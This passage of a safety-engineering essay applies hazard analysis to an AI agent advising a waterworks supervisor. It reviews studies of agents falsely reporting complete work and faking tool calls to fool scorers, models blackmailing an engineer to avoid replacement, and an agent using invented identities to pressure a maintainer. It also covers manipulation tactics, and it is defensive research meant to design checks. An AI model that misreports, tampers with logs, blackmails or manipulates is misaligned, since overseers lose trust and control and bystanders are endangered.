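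Models also varied widely in how often they made false claims and how often they left gaps unmentioned. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of them and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 left files unopened in 82 runs, made a false claim in only 8 and left the gap unmentioned in 54. Judged on false statements alone, Grok-4.6 would rank as the most honest of the 12 models, although its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

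These rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in settings with deliberately introduced problems, such as broken tools or mismatched sources. The agents typically concealed the problem by guessing results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. Changes to the prompt reduced this only slightly.

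Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what customer-service agents told customers with the state of the database afterwards. Among 1,730 failed attempts, the agent claimed success in 36% and acknowledged the failure in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This might mean that agents report more honestly to people who can check, but telecom was the only such setting, and Advani says that more are needed to establish the cause.

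In the same work, Advani asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real successes, even when given the full task specification. The judges took confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the job. This matters for plants where the receiver is a program, like the waterworks' calendar agent. A second AI agent that reads the first one's emails is therefore a poor safeguard if it sees only what the supervisor sees.

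### Whether readers notice

In the third step, the analyst assumes that the supervisor won't catch an error in an email. Trials with doctors give some idea of how pessimistic this assumption is, because a doctor who receives a wrong recommendation from an AI system can still examine the case.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received output from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

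When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases after seeing a diagnosis alone and in about 30% after seeing step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses, they matched its wrong first answer in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was also wrong. This result is uncomfortable because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one answer too early. The comparison is weakened because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so the groups did not always see the same errors. The figures also include cases where radiologists would have reached the wrong answer without help.

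A smaller trial used errors that researchers inserted deliberately. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions and the other received suggestions with clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Training and the choice of whether to consult ChatGPT did not fully protect these physicians. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

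An earlier experiment comes closest to the waterworks, where the supervisor has accepted the agent's advice for months. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

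Many readers therefore catch errors, and the share who do varies greatly with the format of the advice and how much they trust it. STPA's assumption is too pessimistic about the average reader, but it is close to how some groups behaved.

An agent's explanation might make errors harder for a reader to catch. Carlucci and colleagues say that anchoring in code review doesn't depend on time pressure, so careful reviewers would anchor on the agent's explanation too. In their model, a monitoring system checks the agent's sessions only after they end, so its risk score may arrive after the reviewer has approved the code. The reviewer then relies mainly on the agent's code and explanation and the submitting engineer's endorsement.

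They argue this from a model built from public documents. They observed no reviewers, and they say only the developers have the data to show how severe the effect is. The radiology trial seems to point the other way. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. But part of that gain may come from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect.

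Both findings could be true. An explanation may help a reader who compares it with independent evidence, such as an X-ray, and mislead one who judges the work by it. On most nights the supervisor has nothing to compare the agent's explanation with, so the analyst should probably assume the less favourable case. If the agent blames a drop in flow on a faulty meter when the pump is failing, it makes a false statement and gives the supervisor a reason to disregard the next low reading.

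### Whether intent matters

None of the three UCAs mentions the agent's intent. Someone could object that an analysis misses the most important fact about the agent if it treats a lie and an honest mistake alike.

If a false email leads a supervisor to switch to a dead pump, under-chlorinated water enters the mains whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The agent's intent only helps to explain how the false email came about, so it belongs in the fourth step. Putting intent in the UCA would also mean missing dangerous emails, because an analyst who looked only for lies would not record a sincere error.

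In the fourth step, though, intent makes a real difference. The false statement about the standby could have any of these causes, and each calls for a different kind of remedy:

| Loss scenario | Why the agent calls the standby ready | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | A sensor shows that the standby has power, not that it can pump | A sensor that measures flow |
| No feedback | The agent has no reading and guesses | A reading, or an admission that there is none |
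| Habit from training | Training rewarded reports that looked complete | Different training, and checks against records |
| Deceit | The agent wants fewer call-outs and hides whatever would cause one | Checks that the agent cannot influence |

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work when the grader can't tell it from the real thing. A habit learned this way is neither an honest mistake nor a lie in the ordinary sense. They note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The pressure to appear finished could come from many parts of training, so one correction may not be enough.

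Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, compare an agent that carries out two steps of a five-step cyberattack but reports completing all five with a worker who might feel compelled to report that every prescribed step is done. They borrow a distinction from research on human error between the person approach, which looks for the fault in the individual, and the system approach, which also changes the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less harm. For an AI agent, the person approach mostly means retraining the model. They argue for combining it with changes to the agent's interfaces and its role in the system. This combination suits STPA well and doesn't require analysts to decide first whether the agent meant to mislead.

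Researchers who want to separate dishonesty from error need a record of what the model believed. Honesty benchmarks, as Smyth and colleagues describe them, first elicit a belief from the model and then put it under pressure to contradict that belief. A model that was wrong from the start would give the same wrong answer both times, so a changed answer shows the model contradicting something it had already stated. Smyth and colleagues instead compare reports with records, and Advani does much the same with the database, without establishing what the model believed. These designs show that a report was false but not why, so an analyst can use them to identify which UCAs are realistic. The benchmarks that elicit beliefs are more useful for deciding between loss scenarios.

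Deceit also undermines methods that assume there is none. Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so its results may not hold for an agent that is trying to evade its monitors. They also say that none of the patterns they found with FRAM, including the anchored reviewer, requires strategic intent.

Checks against records have the same problem. If an agent overclaims by habit, its log still accurately shows which files it opened, and anyone can compare its report with that log. A deceptive agent might change the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues, citing an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, report that agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with the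 transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. At the waterworks, the agent's own log would show whether it had skipped the check on the standby pump by mistake, but a supervisor worried about deceit would need a reading straight from the pump.

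## Finding pressuring content

A reading taken directly from the pump would expose a false statement about it, but it wouldn't counter the remark that the manager is tired of call-outs. A supervisor may already know that the duty pump is failing, demand is high and the standby is not ready, and the remark still makes a call-out seem like a worse option.

The winter with no standby pump shows how much difference this can make. The supervisor regarded one unsafe wait as ten times as bad as a call-out, and so waited only if the probability of a failing pump was at most 0.1. Let c be what a call-out seems to cost the supervisor, measured in ordinary call-outs, and t the highest probability at which the supervisor will wait. Then

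t = c / 10.

Without pressure, c is 1. An email that makes the supervisor dread the manager's reaction might raise c to 2, and t to 0.2, without changing what the supervisor believes about the pump. By the formula for selective reports, the agent can then leave out 58% of the failures instead of 26% before the supervisor stops trusting its "nothing to flag" emails. Over the 90 high-demand nights, that allows 15 unsafe waits instead of 7. If c reaches 3, the supervisor waits on all 90 nights even without reassurance from the agent, and 27 of those waits are unsafe.

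Complete reports give some protection. If the agent reports every failure, c has to reach 10 before the supervisor will wait beside a pump that is certainly failing. But an analyst who checks emails only for wrong beliefs about the plant will never ask about c. (The model is crude. Nobody carries a number like c in their head, and a supervisor in a rush may not weigh the costs at all.)

### Kinds of pressure

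The guideword grid already covers most forms of pressure but spreads them across attention, costs and the speaker, so the table collects them. Except in the first row, each statement ends "while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]", and the supervisor may know both facts.

| Kind | Test question | The agent provides an email that ... |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Does the message give the receiver less time than there really is? | tells the supervisor to switch pumps within two minutes, while the standby is not ready and demand will stay low until six [H-1] |
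| Threat | Does the message attach a penalty to the safe option? | warns that the next call-out will go on the supervisor's record |
| Emotional appeal | Would the message still favour the same option without the guilt, fear or pity? | dwells on the engineer's new baby, who has only just fallen asleep |
| Claimed authority | Does the message rely on somebody's rank instead of their reasons? | mentions that head office prefers to leave pumps until the day shift |
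| Flattery | Does one option let the receiver live up to a compliment? | praises the supervisor as the only one who never needs the engineer |
| Repetition | Has the receiver already answered this? | recommends waiting for the fifth time, after four refusals |

Fact-checking will catch some of these emails, such as one with an invented deadline, but it will miss those that apply pressure with true statements. For example, head office may really prefer to wait, and the baby may really be asleep.

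In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for a similar set of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, false promises, maligning other people, and making someone doubt either their surroundings or their own perception. Their list leaves out flattery, rank and repetition. Pressure to conform ("every other shift leaves it until morning") fits under claimed authority, with the majority in place of a boss. The table has no entry for self-doubt, and an analyst should probably add one wherever receivers can check the process themselves, because a message like "You misread that gauge last week" discourages the supervisor from opening the sensor screens.

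### A true alarm also presses

Early one morning, the duty pump is failing and the standby is in pieces, so the agent writes: "Under-chlorinated water will start reaching the town at six. People could fall ill. Call the engineer now." The email contains a deadline, an appeal to fear and an order, but it is also about the best email the agent could send.

If the plant banned frightening or urgent language, the agent might write "Duty pump flow is below its usual range", and a busy supervisor might leave that until later. This message is also an unsafe control action: "The agent provides an email that reports the failing duty pump as a routine note while demand is about to rise [H-1]." The HAZOP guide words "more" and "less" therefore both apply to urgency.

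STPA can handle this because whether a message is hazardous depends on its context, as it does for a brake command. The same three sentences would be a false alarm on a night when both pumps are sound. Thomas's contradiction check helps the analyst define the context. If sending an urgent email and not sending one both seem hazardous in the same context, the analyst has probably described it too coarsely. In this case, "at night" needs to be split by the state of the pumps and the level of demand.

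An analyst can therefore write these unsafe control actions without deciding whether an email is manipulative. That question arises when somebody turns them into rules, because a rule against pressure must still allow warnings that are true.

### Where philosophers draw the line

Akbulut and colleagues set out the usual distinctions between kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to think. Manipulation deliberately gets around their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, and deception is a special case of it. Coercion forcibly restricts people's options, and nudging changes how the options appear.

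Philosophers would disagree about the remark on the manager's mood. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence. The remark is in plain view, so on their account only the agent's reason for including it could make it manipulative. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden but is always careless, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the influence shows the other person good reasons. By that standard, the remark is manipulative if the agent included it merely because such remarks reduce call-outs. Robert Noggle looks for a faulty mental state in the person being influenced, which here would be giving the manager's temper more weight than the town's water.

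Klenk's account seems the most useful for an AI agent because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists several ways manipulation could arise in language models. They might imitate manipulative text from the internet, or manipulation might help them reach some other goal. Training on human approval could also cause it, since authoritative wording may lead raters to approve wrong answers. A model could then write with borrowed authority just because that wording earned approval in training. In STPA, this is a cause to identify in the fourth step.

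Sources also disagree about whether manipulation has to cause harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm, because it disrespects the person's ability to decide. When they consider outcomes, they ask whether the change goes against the interests of the person the model influenced. An analyst using STPA needs to ask about harm to other people too, because a supervisor who waits to please the manager may be better off for it while people who never saw the email fall ill.

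### Telling a true alarm from manipulation

A plant can most easily check whether a message's urgency matches the plant's state. If the agent writes in an email that demand will rise at six, somebody can compare this with the demand record. The agent often won't know the state for certain, so a rule has to refer to the agent's evidence. If there is a 30% chance that the pump is failing, the agent should state that figure and still urge action, because the supervisor, when not under pressure, wants to act on any chance above 10%. This test can't assess appeals to guilt, flattery or mentions of the manager's mood, because they don't correspond to anything in the plant.

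An analyst could also ask whether the receiver could still refuse. This test works for threats, but it wrongly counts a true alarm as pressure, because a responsible supervisor has no real choice but to act on it. It also misses most other pressure, such as flattery, because people can refuse a flatterer but often don't.

A third option is to ask whether the receiver would object if they learned the method. A supervisor would probably be grateful to learn that the agent had worded an alarm to make someone get up and respond, but would be angry to learn that it had tried several wordings over the winter and kept the one that produced the fewest call-outs.

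| Message | Does the urgency match the state? | Could the supervisor refuse? | Would the supervisor object to the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Yes | Not responsibly | No |
| The same alarm with sound pumps | No | Not responsibly, if they believe it | Yes |
| "The manager is tired of call-outs" | Nothing to compare | Yes | Yes, if the agent chose it to prevent a call-out |
| Fifth recommendation to wait | Nothing to compare, unless it gives a deadline | Yes | Probably |

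Asking about objections covers the most cases but is the hardest test to apply, because people don't reliably complain about what influences them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics for keeping them in the conversation. The most effective was a curiosity hook, in which the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say. People who got the hook sent 3.60 further messages on average, against 0.23 after a plain farewell and 1.59 when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm. In a sample of 50 conversations per tactic in which people had kept writing, the hook also drew the fewest negative reactions, at 4.1%, against 32.6% for the grabbed arm.

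If a message influences people less once they are told about the method, that doesn't prove manipulation either, because people may discount an honest advocate too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it intends to, even though 95.7% of the chatbot's claims in that study scored above the threshold for accuracy. An analyst would have to ask the supervisors, ideally showing them real emails and explaining how the agent came to write them.

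For the waterworks, it makes sense to check an email's claims about time or danger against conditions at the plant, and to ask about objections for everything else. Asking about refusal adds little, except for threats.

### Agents that have pressed people

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which language models resorted to blackmail. As Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the engineer 96% of the time. The lowest rate Nolan gives is 79%, for DeepSeek-R1.

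Anthropic's researchers said that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options. The rates therefore don't show how often a working agent would do this, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The simulation is still a clear example of a threat that a fact check would miss, because the affair was real within the story.

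Agents have since pressured real people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking challenges 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent took the worst of these actions while trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

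The set-up contributed to this behaviour. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in some runs it acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

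An analyst might write the unsafe control action as "The agent provides a comment under an invented name that supports its own code change while the change contains malicious code." Each comment could be mild on its own. The pressure comes from the number of people who seem to agree, so besides asking about repetition, the analyst also needs to ask whether the several speakers are really one.

The other case concerns Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh interprets the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. On the same blog, he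 quotes a second post in which the agent listed lessons that included "Fight back".

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack, and published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained the line "Don't stand down" but no instruction to harm anyone. The owner usually answered the agent's questions about feedback with something like "you respond, dont ask me". On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed it, and a 5% chance that no agent existed and a human wrote everything. This uncertainty matters only in the fourth step of a hazard analysis, because the message put the same pressure on Shambaugh whoever wrote it.

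The attack was also public, so its receivers included anyone who later searched for Shambaugh's name. He wonders how it would affect another AI system's answer if a future employer asked about him. An analyst who lists only the person under pressure as a receiver would miss these other receivers.

Neither maintainer gave in, but these actions stay on the list under STPA's worst-case rule. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

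### How well pressure works

The best evidence on how often models use pressure comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards that favoured one side. They then stated their view again and chose whether to act on it, in some cases with money from their bonus. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

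Another language model judged the replies in the policy chats. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the chat model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The second figure is more worrying for the waterworks, because a manager might well give an agent a goal like "keep call-outs down".

More pressure did not reliably mean more influence. The model instructed to manipulate people often changed no more minds than the one without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the surroundings correlated with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. The participants also had little to fear from a chatbot, whereas the supervisor has a real manager. Still, an analyst shouldn't rank emails by how pushy they sound.

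A large volume of plausible claims may influence people more than any of the six kinds of pressure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems shifted political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, and wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to nothing, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

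This result is awkward for the definition of rational persuasion, which treats facts as a legitimate way to change someone's mind. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed unable to tell when claims were inaccurate, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will persuade, or whether people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If it is the last of these, a long list of reasons to wait influences the supervisor in much the same way as rank does. The analyst should apply the guideword "excessive", under attention and time, to such a list even when every item on it is true.

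AI also affected how much real money people gave, raising donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus compared with a neutral chat, against 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. A shift in attitude of 12.9 points faded to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading offers little protection at the waterworks, where the supervisor decides within minutes of reading and another email arrives the next night.

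### Conversations that last too long or end too soon

STPA's fourth type applies to conversations because, unlike a single email, they have a duration. Companion apps provide the clearest example of conversations that go on too long. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. In five of them, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were attempts to keep the user talking, with rates from 13.5% to 59% across the apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, which suggests that designers can avoid the behaviour.

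In one experiment, of the people who kept writing in the conversations the researchers read, 75.4% also repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to a machine. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

At the waterworks, the two faults look like this:

- The agent continues to argue for waiting too long, after the supervisor has decided to call out the engineer, while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1].
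- The agent stops warning about the duty pump too soon, before the supervisor has replied, while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1].

A rule that the agent may raise each matter only once would stop it from pressing the supervisor after an answer, but would also prevent it from following up when there has been none. The context of the control action should therefore include whether the supervisor has answered.

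If the agent sends separate emails, the analyst can instead treat each one as its own action and put the history into the context, as in "provides a recommendation to wait that the supervisor has already refused twice". This follows Thomas's advice to turn timing into a condition. It also gives designers something the agent's software can count, such as refusals.

Repetition works even on people who nearly always say no. Suppose a supervisor refuses an unsafe request 95% of the time, and the agent may ask again after each refusal. The probability of at least one approval in n attempts is

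1 − 0.95^n,

which is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A firm supervisor would do better and a tired one worse.

### Approval requests that nobody reads

Repetition can also do harm when every request is new. Suppose the plant now lets the agent adjust the filters and pump speeds after the supervisor approves each change. Reading a request properly takes three minutes. The supervisor estimates that approving a bad one would cause them 300 minutes of trouble. Reading is worth the effort only if more than one request in a hundred is bad.

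| Requests per month | Bad ones | Time to read them all | Trouble that reading prevents | What a supervisor counting minutes does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.5 hours | 10 hours | Reads them |
| 500 | 2 | 25 hours | 10 hours | Approves them unread |

Both bad changes go through even though the second agent is more careful and asks about everything, because its harmless requests have made reading them a poor use of the supervisor's time. In deciding whether to read them, the supervisor also doesn't consider the effects on the town, so the plant can't leave that trade-off to the supervisor. An analyst could write, "The agent provides an approval request for a pump speed that is too low while the supervisor has stopped reading its requests [H-1]." The context here, that the supervisor has stopped reading, is a fact about the control room, like the supervisor's belief about the standby,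 and the agent contributed to it.

EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to control-room alarm systems, treats an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, which allows nearly 48 in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor might handle 48 brief alarms but could not properly read 48 requests at three minutes each, which would take almost two and a half hours. The limit also would not catch an agent that keeps pressing the same point, because five recommendations to wait are far below it.

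The overall approval rate won't reveal the problem either. A careful supervisor who read all 500 requests would approve 498 of them, or 99.6%, and one who read none would approve 100%. The plant can tell these supervisors apart only by whether they approve the two bad requests.

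## Writing constraints on messages that can be checked

After listing the unsafe emails, the next step is to turn them into rules for the agent. In STPA, this mostly means rewording each unsafe action as its opposite, so "Autobrake brakes too late after touchdown" becomes "Autobrake must brake within TBD seconds after touchdown". Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) because an engineer still has to supply the number. Once the number is set, anyone with a recording of the landing can check whether Autobrake met the constraint.

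Rewording an unsafe control action as a constraint works less well when the action is a message. "The agent provides a misleading email" becomes "The agent must not provide a misleading email", but no instrument measures how misleading an email is. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* offers a constraint of this kind, that a system "does not produce faulty information or warns the user if it does". The system can only give that warning if it already knows which of its information is faulty.

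*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats a constraint that is too vague to test as a fault. Its hazard-analysis tool provides one slot for a constraint beside each unsafe control action and searches the text for vague wording. That search might catch "the system should be safe", but "the agent must not mislead the supervisor" contains no vague word and still does not specify a test. A more reliable check is to ask what reading or record would show that the agent had broken the constraint.

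| Fault | Constraint that names no test | Constraint that a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent must not misstate the standby's condition | The agent may call the standby ready only if its flow meter showed flow in a test within the last 12 hours |
| Misleading truth | The agent must not give misleading answers | Any answer about a pump must show its current flow and the time of the reading, at most five minutes ago |
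| Withheld fact | The agent must not leave out anything important | Any recommendation to wait must show the duty pump's current flow, the time of that reading, the demand and the standby's status |
| Repetition | The agent must not pester the supervisor | The agent must not repeat a recommendation that the supervisor has refused unless a reading has changed since |

The numbers are invented, and a real plant's engineers would set their own. The checkable constraints are also stricter than the unsafe control actions behind them. The constraint on waiting applies every night, including nights when both pumps are sound and an email that left out the standby would do no harm. The plant rules out some harmless emails so that checking a message doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether it misleads.

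A plant can enforce such constraints in several ways. The most restrictive limits what the agent can write at all.

### A fixed set of messages

Air traffic control already works largely this way. Pilots and controllers use standard phrases on the radio, and many also exchange text over a system called controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). Most CPDLC messages are templates with blanks for an altitude, a speed or a position. The American rules are in *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, from the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. Each template has a set of permitted replies. A pilot answers an instruction with WILCO (understood, and will comply), UNABLE or STANDBY, and answers a notice that radar service has ended with ROGER, which only confirms that the message arrived.

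Air traffic controllers can also send free text, but they must not use it for instructions. The only correct reply to it is ROGER, so a pilot can't accept an instruction sent that way. For flights over the ocean, the same FAA chapter calls for templates over free text as far as possible and requires a voice backup. ICAO's *Use of Free Text Messages in CPDLC Operations* (2018), a working paper for the UN's civil aviation agency, restricts the link to messages that are not time-critical, because a voice reply usually takes seconds and a text reply much longer.

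Even the reasons are standard. In the American domestic message set, an air traffic controller can add "due to traffic" or "due to airspace restriction", and a pilot can add "due to weather" or "due to aircraft performance". The set has no template for saying that a manager is tired of diversions, or for making a threat or giving a compliment.

Ships' crews use a similar list, the International Maritime Organization's Standard Marine Communication Phrases. It includes eight optional markers, such as INSTRUCTION, ADVICE and WARNING, that a speaker puts before a message to make its purpose clear. ADVICE leaves the decision with the receiver. A marker like this might have helped the Norwegian drone operators who could not tell orders from remarks.

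The waterworks could manage with five templates:

- DUTY PUMP FLOW [value] AT [time]. DEMAND [high / low]. STANDBY PUMP [ready / not ready / unknown].
- ADVICE: WAIT UNTIL [time].
- ADVICE: SWITCH PUMPS.
- ADVICE: CALL ENGINEER.
- CANCEL LAST ADVICE.

The supervisor would reply WILL DO or UNABLE. The plant should not adopt the reply STANDBY. If every piece of advice must include the status line, this format covers the guidewords "missing" and "ambiguous" for the three facts, and most of "excessive". It also prevents the agent from using guilt, flattery or someone else's authority. It does not address "wrong", because the agent can still enter a false value or advise waiting on the wrong night. The agent can also send the same advice nine times, and it can't report a problem that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

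Standard wording helps only if people use it correctly. An FAA study summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (1997) examined nine hours of radio traffic at three approach control facilities and found at least one error, often a missing key word, in 40% of 2,500 units of air traffic controllers' speech. Software can do better because it can reject any message that doesn't match a template.

Radio instructions have a further check called readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the air traffic controller listens for mistakes. In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1994) examined 8,444 messages from ten American control towers and found 19 wrong readbacks, 7 of which the controller did not notice. Four of the 19 confused left and right runways with the same number. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), who worked on software to detect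 wrong readbacks, write in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that uncorrected ones are one cause of runway incursions.

A readback at the waterworks would show the agent what the supervisor had understood, which is feedback it otherwise lacks. But a readback only catches errors in transmission. If the agent wrongly reports that the standby is ready, the supervisor can repeat "standby ready" correctly and the readback will not reveal the mistake.

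### Fields that a program compares with live data

To guard against wrong values, the plant can supply them instead of the agent. For example, an FAA document describes aircraft that fill in parts of their data link reports automatically, so that the content reflects the actual situation on board. Some air traffic services also request the route loaded in the aircraft and compare it with the route they cleared.

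At the waterworks, a program would copy the flow, the demand and the standby's status from the sensors when the message goes out. It would then look up the advice in the table of decisions. If the duty pump is failing and demand is high, the program would not attach ADVICE: WAIT.

Fields also make omissions easier to see. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models notice that something is missing from a text. The models did poorly, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each place where content had been removed. An ordinary email can't have such placeholders because nobody knows in advance where the gap will be, but a form's empty fields serve the same purpose. A program can detect an empty demand field without a language model.

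The program fills in the fields itself by copying gauge readings, which avoids the false alarms and missed errors that can occur when it extracts numbers from the agent's prose instead. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic check on numbers in generated financial text with human judgements of 50 samples. The check missed only 1.1% of overt fabrications but 46.6% of errors of magnitude. It also raised false alarms at a rate of 13.0%, mostly because a correct figure appeared in another format, such as "$X million".

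The plant also has to decide what happens when a message fails the check. If the program blocks the whole message, the supervisor hears nothing and waits, which may be the wrong decision. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives "output validation suppressing correct answers" as an example of an unsafe control action. So the program should drop the advice but still send the fields, with a fixed note that the advice failed its check. It should also send the fields whenever a reading crosses a limit, without waiting for the agent, in case the agent sends nothing. This makes the program a controller, so the analyst should add a row for it to the table of unsafe control actions.

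Readings go out of date too. The FAA requires air traffic controllers to restate the whole clearance by voice when they replace an open data link clearance that has several parts. The waterworks could adopt the same rule so that the supervisor doesn't combine a new recommendation with an old status line.

Required fields cover wrong or missing information about the process, and the age of a reading. They don't cover facts that have no field, such as an almost empty chlorine tank, or faults in the sensors themselves. The cost is mainly for instruments, such as a flow meter on the standby.

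### Checking free text before it goes out

If the plant wants the agent to write ordinary prose, a person or another model can check each email before it goes out. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of fault.

Checkers are best at catching false statements. *HalluPeer* (2026) looked for fabricated claims in 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Expert readers judged that 20 of them contained such claims. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of these and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other reviews. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the others, so people would have to read 272 reviews.

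Some detectors flag the wrong messages. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a purpose-built detector whose flags were right only 36% to 57% of the time. The detector marked refusals and incomplete answers as failures, so a second model had to re-read everything it flagged. At the waterworks, such a detector might block "I cannot see the standby's status", the sentence the supervisor most needs.

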